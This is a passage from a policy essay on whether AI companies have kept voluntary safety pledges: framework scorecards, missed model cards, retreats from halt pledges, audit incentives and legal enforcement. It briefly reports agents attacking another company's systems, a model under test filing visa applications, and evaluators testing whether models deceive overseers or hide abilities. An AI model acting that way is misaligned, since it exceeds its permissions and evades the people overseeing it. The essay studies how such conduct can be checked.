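| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
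| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | No | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | 8% |

All twenty signatories of the Seoul text promised the three elements in the table, but by the end of 2025 only the first six companies listed had all three in their frameworks. METR's test is lenient, since an element only has to be present to count.

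Stelling and colleagues were stricter, and marked a company down for writing that it "may consider" a step instead of committing to it. Many frameworks use such language about pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, and the industries that meet it have had decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so unrealistic criteria don't fully explain the low scores. G42's third-place score calls for some caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the company's framework.

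Just after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) also found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. The group gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It described the risk thresholds at all the companies as vague.

### Models released without a safety report

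Outsiders can see whether a company follows its framework only if the company reports on each new model. Developers usually do this in a model card or system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. The best-known disputes over broken AI pledges concern cards that companies published late or not at all.

xAI had committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. It published one that August, about six weeks later. xAI's thresholds are a more serious matter. Stelling and colleagues point out that the draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published the month after Grok 4 came out. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so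 it isn't clear that xAI broke its word. But if a company can take out a threshold that its model has just passed, the threshold doesn't restrain it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, some by outside testers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it didn't need one because the model was not at the frontier.

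Google and OpenAI accepted the facts but disputed whether the promise applied. OpenAI had the better case, since the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI already had stronger models. Google's reply was harder to defend, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available to the public and led a popular ranking at the time. Still, the Seoul text doesn't say how soon after a release a company must report its tests, so neither side could prove its point.

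### The promise to halt

Companies can publish a framework without changing their plans, but a promise to halt becomes harder to keep as models approach the thresholds that trigger it. The most recent evidence is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers on information up to 3 June 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

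Weakening a framework doesn't by itself break the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company that changed its framework without explaining why would more clearly breach them. Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some revisions weakened commitments without clear justification, and they complained that outsiders can't tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies keep a log of changes. The revisions are also hard to keep up with. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026.

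The coordination explanation predicts that when one firm retreats from its pledge, others follow. Four leading developers retreated, but they didn't simply follow a leader. OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its safeguards, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Each developer also had its own reason to retreat, because its models were becoming capable enough for the promise to constrain it. A company that had never meant to keep its promise would have done the same. There is no public record of a developer halting a model because it had crossed a Seoul threshold. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, but it did so after its agents had attacked another company's systems.

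The index grades companies on 37 indicators, including the promise to halt. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also asked companies how far they had carried out their frameworks. Two years after Seoul, Anthropic and Meta said most of their policies were fully in operation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind described theirs as in progress. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these answers.

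Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because those companies' customers can add their own safety controls. That may account for some of Mistral's low marks, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta has one and has also released the weights of many models.

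### Pledges with little evidence so far

There is little evidence on whether companies follow the EU code. The AI Safety Index records only which companies signed it. Companies send most of the relevant documents to the AI Office, which doesn't have to publish them. The Commission's power to demand information, inspect models or order a recall was not due to start until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is also too early to judge whether companies have kept the 2026 White House accord, because its first deadline is 31 December.

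In February 2024 twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a narrower pledge at the Munich Security Conference to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed the results a year later. The companies had described various steps, but the accord did not require them to report in a common form or let anyone check their claims, so the Brennan Center, like Wang and colleagues, had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to disclose.

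### What the companies would have done anyway

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a pledge worked, because the company might have done the same things without it. To estimate a pledge's additional effect, meaning what companies did because of it, researchers would need scores from before and after the signing, both for signatories and for similar companies that didn't sign. Suppose signatories went from 40 to 60 on some scale while the others went from 30 to 45. Of the signatories' 20-point improvement, 15 points probably had other causes, which leaves an additional effect of 5 points.

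No study of AI pledges has all four numbers. Wang and colleagues have one, the signatories' score at the end of 2024. They acknowledge that this score doesn't show whether companies changed their behaviour, and they recommend that signatories report within about six months on what they did for each commitment.

A few companies that didn't sign appear in other scorecards. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates developers on how much they disclose about their models. Among the six companies scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. AI21, an Israeli developer, has signed none of the joint pledges. Its rise is weak evidence against the view that signing makes companies more open,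 because it is a single company and the index covers many subjects that the pledges leave out, such as the sources of training data.

In another rough comparison, using the AI Safety Index, signing seems to have made little difference among four companies. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, scored 0.88 overall on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Alibaba, which didn't, scored 0.87. DeepSeek, which didn't sign either, scored 0.47, and Mistral, which signed in both Seoul and Brussels, came last with 0.33. If anything, the signatories' scores are inflated, because the index counts signatures among its indicators. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek had made pledges too, having adopted the Chinese industry's own safety commitments in December 2024.

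The Seoul frameworks are the most likely case of a pledge leading companies to do something they would not have done otherwise. Twelve of the twenty signatories published one, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had done so before they signed, so the pledge could have caused at most eight. Five of those eight, plus a draft from xAI, came out just before the deadline. No law required them at that point, and six companies in three countries are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight independently, so the pledge almost certainly affected when they published.

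It is less clear whether these companies would have published frameworks later without the Seoul pledge. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to have a public framework, which probably covers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The pledge may have led those four to publish eleven months earlier than they otherwise would have. This assumes that California would have passed the same law without the Seoul frameworks to build on. The law probably doesn't cover Naver, Cohere or G42, so they are more likely to have published because of the pledge.

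The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are also weaker. Stelling and colleagues scored the three that existed before it at 29 percent on average, and the nine that came afterwards at 16 percent. This would make sense if the first three companies had their own reasons to write a framework and many of the others mainly needed something to publish by February. G42 is an exception, with a higher score than Google DeepMind.

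It is harder still to find an additional effect of the pledges on how companies build and test models. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 may be one, since both companies had promised the White House a year earlier to share information with governments. But Biden's executive order had come in between, and the institute was asking for access. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, after expanding its framework and its internal and external testing. It had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier and refused to sign the EU code the previous summer. SB 53, which had just come into force, explains the timing more simply.

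## How compliance could be checked

Several disputes over whether AI companies had broken their pledges ended without a verdict, because the promise was vague or the company held the evidence. An effective check needs a clause precise enough to fail, an indicator of failure, evidence about that indicator, an independent reviewer, and a consequence. The European carmakers' promise had all of these except the consequence, so people could see that the carmakers had missed their target, but nobody could fine them.

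How big the consequence must be depends on how likely it is. Let *c* be what compliance costs a company, *F* the penalty for a breach, and *p* the chance that a breach leads to the penalty. A company that looks only at its own costs complies if

*p* × *F* ≥ *c*.

If the cost is 10 and the penalty is 40, *p* must be at least 25 percent. The penalty includes any fine and everything else the company would lose, such as customers, staff or a president's goodwill.

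A breach leads to a penalty only if every part of the check works. If each of the five parts works three times out of four, independently of the others, the chance of a penalty is 0.75⁵, or 24 percent. That is just below the one-in-four chance needed, so the company does slightly better by breaking its promise.

A company can also comply in form only. Suppose a thorough audit costs 10 and a superficial one costs 2. Everyone would notice if a company had no auditor, but outsiders would have only a 5 percent chance of discovering that an audit was superficial.

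| Company's choice | Cost of the audit | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Superficial audit | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Thorough audit | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The superficial audit saves the company 8, so the chance of exposing it would have to rise to 8/40, or 20 percent, for the thorough audit to cost no more. Checking that an auditor exists doesn't raise that chance, however reliable the check is.

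### The accord's first deadlines

The 2026 White House accord will soon provide a real case. On 3 December, the six signatories agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes much of the White House's statement. The statement doesn't define success for any of the steps, so the second column below gives a reasonable but unofficial reading.

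| Step | What should count as met | What outsiders could see | How a company could meet it in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team, by 31 December 2026 | A named head, enough staff, and authority to inspect models and order repairs | An announcement, perhaps job titles | Rename an existing team and give it no new powers |
| External auditor, by 31 December 2026 | A signed contract with a firm that has no stake in the result and can see the controls at work | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | Agree a narrow scope, or hire the firm that designed the controls |
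| Roadmap for technical controls, by 31 December 2026 | A list of controls with a date for each | The roadmap itself | List general aims with distant dates |
| Minimum internal standards, by 31 January 2027 | Written standards that a model could fail | Only what the company publishes | Write down what staff already do |
| Board committee meeting, by 31 January 2027 | Independent directors receive the auditors' reports and record a judgement | At most, the date and the members | Hold a short meeting with nothing to review |

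The roadmap is the only item the companies have promised to announce. They could complete the other four in private, and journalists would have to take the word of the companies or the White House.

The promise to hold a committee meeting is the weakest, because each company says only that it "will aim" to hold it by the end of January. If the committee never meets, the company can still say that it aimed to hold the meeting. The committee may also have little to discuss, since an auditor hired on 31 December would have had only a month to work and has no deadline.

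The auditor's task has become vaguer since September. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord called for "independent assessments" of whether a company's controls were "operating as intended". In the December statement, the auditor's role is "to monitor model safety". An auditor can monitor safety for years without reaching a finding, which an assessment would require. The companies may not have meant to change the task, but the December wording would make a thin audit easier to defend.

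News reports disagree about whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding", citing Semafor. But the Semafor article, as quoted by Political Wire, describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord", and Stan also writes that the pledges remain voluntary. Semafor's description is safer, because the White House has not stated any penalty and LaCasse notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date.

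The task force would be the natural body to decide whether a company had missed a deadline. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber and colleagues reported. Five days later he announced the task force. Its members include the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and David Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so it should finish in mid-February, about two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, also runs a working group on the accord with the national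 cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

These officials can telephone a chief executive and expect an answer, which no journalist can. But their independence is limited, because the president they serve signed the accord himself, and a public finding that a signatory had ignored it would embarrass him too.

### Public disclosure and outside audits

Each method of checking finds some breaches and misses others.

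| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Missing documents and weakened thresholds | Selective or false statements |
| Outside audit | Controls that don't exist or that staff ignore | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Evaluators inside the company | Gaps between policy and practice, and the abilities of unreleased models | Whatever the company keeps from them |
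| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed | Near misses and undiscovered failures |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Breaches that few employees know about |
| Regulators | Refusals and false answers, where they can demand documents | Problems they lack the staff or skill to find |

Disclosure is the easiest method, since anyone can read a published document, but it doesn't work when the terms themselves are secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the largest developers met officials in August to discuss the testing scheme that the government then declined to publish. Smaller developers were understandably unhappy about this, since a company can't check even its own conduct against rules it hasn't been allowed to read.

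A company's reasons for its actions are also hard to verify from what it discloses. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, and gave safety as the reason. Outsiders could see the delay, but they would have needed the company's test results and some of its emails to tell whether the reason was safety or something else, such as the model being too expensive to run.

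An auditor can ask for such records, but how far the answers can be trusted depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who decides that the auditor is competent. The accord leaves all of this to each company. The signatories haven't defined who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and an auditor might even judge controls that it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Her description of the accord is accurate, but her proposed remedy deserves more caution because of this commercial interest.

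The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

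AI developers could copy most of this. The six signatories could pay into a fund and have a third party assign the auditors, who would then lose nothing by reporting unfavorable findings. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because alignment, unlike the density of chimney smoke, doesn't yet have an agreed unit.

Financial auditing offers a more familiar model. Since 2002, American law has put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor, and a separate oversight board inspects the audit firms. The accord's board committees could hire the AI auditors in the same way, but nobody yet inspects those auditors, and it isn't obvious who could. Desai thinks an assessment needs both an accountant's skill in testing whether a company followed its own procedures and a technical evaluator's skill in telling whether a model is hiding an ability. She mentions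 a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and its partner AIUC that combines a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside teams have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, which came out before any joint pledge. For GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, they examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how much it could help with laboratory work or hacking. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of o3 received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Access to the final candidates matters because a model can change a lot in the last weeks of training.

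Such tests show what a model can do, but much less about the company, such as whether a manager overruled the safety team. To learn that, an evaluator needs documents and conversations. When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal papers and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. This material allowed METR to judge whether the public version gave a fair impression, which ordinary readers could not do without the same access.

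Evaluators have since gained more access and somewhat more freedom to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In October, Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees access like that of its own staff, as described in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an agreement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

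| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of several developers | Internal models, and private information on how the company uses and monitors them | METR writes the report, but each company approves which private information appears |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

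The evaluator's right to publish largely determines whether such an arrangement tests a pledge or only informs the company. If the developer must approve the publication of every private fact, it can remove the one that shows a breach. Allowing only narrow redactions is much safer, provided the evaluator may tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions. A developer's right to request a delay can also weaken the check, because a finding that appears three months after a model's release comes too late to influence that release.

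Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers and can't lose their access by annoying the bank, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. But METR can publish its findings, an advantage over American bank examiners, who must keep theirs confidential. Legal powers also don't guarantee that problems get fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses there but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

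Money is a smaller problem for METR than for a commercial auditor. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it has long said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though developers have given it free use of their models. It still depends on them for access. Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A thief who wanted a developer's secrets might find a small nonprofit easier to break into than the developer.

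People with the necessary skills and no ties to a developer are also scarce. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's AI law had thirteen writers and five advisers. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they make it hard to find an auditor who has never worked for a developer and doesn't hope to work for one.

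### Incidents and whistleblowers

Incident reports describe what went wrong, so they are the most direct evidence of compliance with the accord's clause on unintended hacking. In October an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications to the State Department. The task force responded by telling all AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so for now the administration would have to enforce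 its warning through other means of pressure.

Reporting an incident brings bad publicity, so companies have a reason not to do it. Suppose the publicity would do a company 6 units of harm, and being caught hiding the incident would do 15. By the same reasoning as before, the company reports only if the chance of discovery is at least 6/15, or 40 percent. The government can encourage reporting by punishing concealment more or by making honest reports less damaging, for example by keeping minor ones confidential. If it punishes the incidents themselves severely, companies will report fewer of them.

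Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that searches its records carefully will find more failures than one that doesn't look. It is more useful for outside researchers to examine individual cases in depth, as METR's July 2026 post on investigating misalignment incidents proposes. The post outlines which questions they should answer and what access they might need.

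Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided to hide, and they sometimes know of a breach before it does any harm. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and salespeople. Protected employees may report violations of the law, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An employee who reported that an audit required by the White House accord was a sham might not be protected, because a sham audit alone violates no Californian law. In Europe, the AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

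The methods work best together. If three of them each have a 10 percent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. That would be just enough to make the company with a cost of 10 and a penalty of 40 comply. But the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. An auditor, an official and a reporter who rely on the same company document will all miss whatever the company left out of it. One employee with her own copy of the test results may therefore add more than a second auditor.

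### When a voluntary promise binds in law

Breaking a voluntary promise isn't necessarily illegal, but a company can get into legal trouble for what it told people about the promise. The broadest American rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

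The FTC has used this power to police voluntary schemes before. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield or its predecessor, two schemes for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. A company that told customers it had joined was making a factual claim. An AI developer that advertises an independent audit it never had would be in the same position.

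The White House accord is a weaker basis for a case. The companies made their promises to the president, few consumers have heard of them, and a promise to "aim" at something is hard to break. The penalty for a first offence is also small, because the FTC usually just obtains an order to stop and can seek large fines only if the company disobeys it. Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. In the formula, *F* is therefore close to zero for the first breach, apart from bad publicity, and very large for the second.

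Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting of 3 December, Stan reported. He therefore knows what the companies promised, but suing one of them would mean announcing that an accord he helps oversee had failed. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he left out the FTC, Duball noted. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws without approval from Washington.

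Under American securities law, investors can also sue over a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, if it caused them a loss. They generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, though buyers who rely on a prospectus usually don't have to. Courts give little weight to lofty promises. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after the chief executive violated the company's published ethics code, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because such codes express aspirations. Courts would probably treat a pledge to develop AI responsibly the same way, but probably not a false statement that an auditor had approved the company's controls.

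Warnings to investors make such cases harder to win. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, as quoted by Duball, that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". A shareholder who read that could hardly claim later to have expected no problems, but could still complain if the company had described a safeguard that didn't exist.

California's SB 53 applies to safety promises more directly. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that copied the accord's promise of an outside audit into its framework would make that promise enforceable in the state. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public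 bodies verify what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

The law has two weaknesses as a check on pledges. First, a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a well-advised company will change a promise before breaking it. Second, the attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation. If a month's delay would cost a developer $50 million, a single fine can't make the delay worthwhile even when detection is certain, so the penalty would have to come mostly from bad publicity.

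California's duty to report incidents also doesn't cover most of the 2026 cases. It applies to critical safety incidents, which generally involve death, injury, a realised catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that ends up inside someone else's website usually meets none of these criteria. Ziosi argues that the state needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the pool of people who can evaluate models.

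The European Union has the strongest formal powers. The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, exercised through the AI Office, were due to start on 2 August 2026. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, so even a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would justify spending €15 million on precautions.

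It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers against any developer. A fine within four months would be surprising, because the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act after opening proceedings in December 2023. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the EU code, so if a signatory neglects a commitment in the code, officials still have to show that it breached the underlying duty in the Act.

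### Observations that would separate the explanations

Better checks would show whether companies kept their promises, but not why they made them. Coordination, cheap talk and regulatory anticipation can all lead a company to have an auditor in place on 31 December. These explanations differ in what they predict the company will do when circumstances change.

| Change | Coordination | Cheap talk | Regulatory anticipation |
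|---|---|---|---|
| The threat of a law fades | Precautions continue while rivals keep theirs | Little change, since the company did little because of the pledge | Precautions shrink, first where outsiders can't see them |
| A rival openly breaks the pledge | Others relax as well | Little change | Others continue while the threat lasts, and press the rival to return |
| Someone offers to verify every signatory | Companies accept, in order to check their rivals | Companies object or narrow the scope | Companies accept if lawmakers are watching |
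| A law makes part of the pledge compulsory | Companies keep the rest if their rivals do | Companies do what the law requires | Companies drop the rest, unless a stricter law is in prospect |

The most informative change would be for the threat of regulation to fade while everything else stayed the same. Suppose Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. The companies would face the same rivals and technical dangers, but much less regulation. If they then let their auditors' contracts expire, it would be hard to dispute that they had made the commitments in anticipation of regulation. A bill that fails in the ordinary way is less useful as a test, because its supporters will try again and the threat remains.

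A rival's defection could come sooner. If one company has no auditor on 1 January 2027 and suffers nothing for it, the other five learn both that a competitor is saving money and that the White House doesn't punish companies for lacking an auditor. Both lessons weaken the incentive to comply, so if the others also relaxed their compliance, it wouldn't be clear which lesson mattered. The cause would be clearer if the defector were visibly punished. Companies that relaxed even then would probably be responding to their rival's conduct, since they would have just seen that the penalty was real.

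An observer can roughly quantify such evidence. Suppose the observer thinks the three explanations are equally likely for a particular company, and the company then relaxes its precautions after a rival defects. If the chance of it doing so was 60 percent under coordination, 10 percent under cheap talk and 20 percent under regulatory anticipation, the probability of coordination rises from one third to 60/90, or 67 percent. These inputs are invented, and the calculation applies to one company at a time, since Anthropic and Meta may have signed for different reasons.

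Companies can offer verification without a crisis or a change in the law. A company that signed to restrain its rivals should want to know whether they are restrained, so it should support a common auditor with common criteria and accept the same inspection itself. A company that signed for appearances would prefer to choose its own auditor and keep the report private. Mascellino noted that the signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they will have to take positions on these questions. If a company refused common inspection because of security or competition law, its motive would be unclear, but a company with those concerns could propose that only the auditor see every firm's records.

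All of these tests require a record of what each company did before the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators in place weeks before the December deadlines existed, so the auditor clause may require little more of them. A new contract at Nvidia or SpaceX would be stronger evidence of the pledge's effect. Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign, are the closest thing to a comparison group because they compete for many of the same customers and face much the same laws. If they appoint similar auditors by the spring, the accord probably isn't why the six signatories did.
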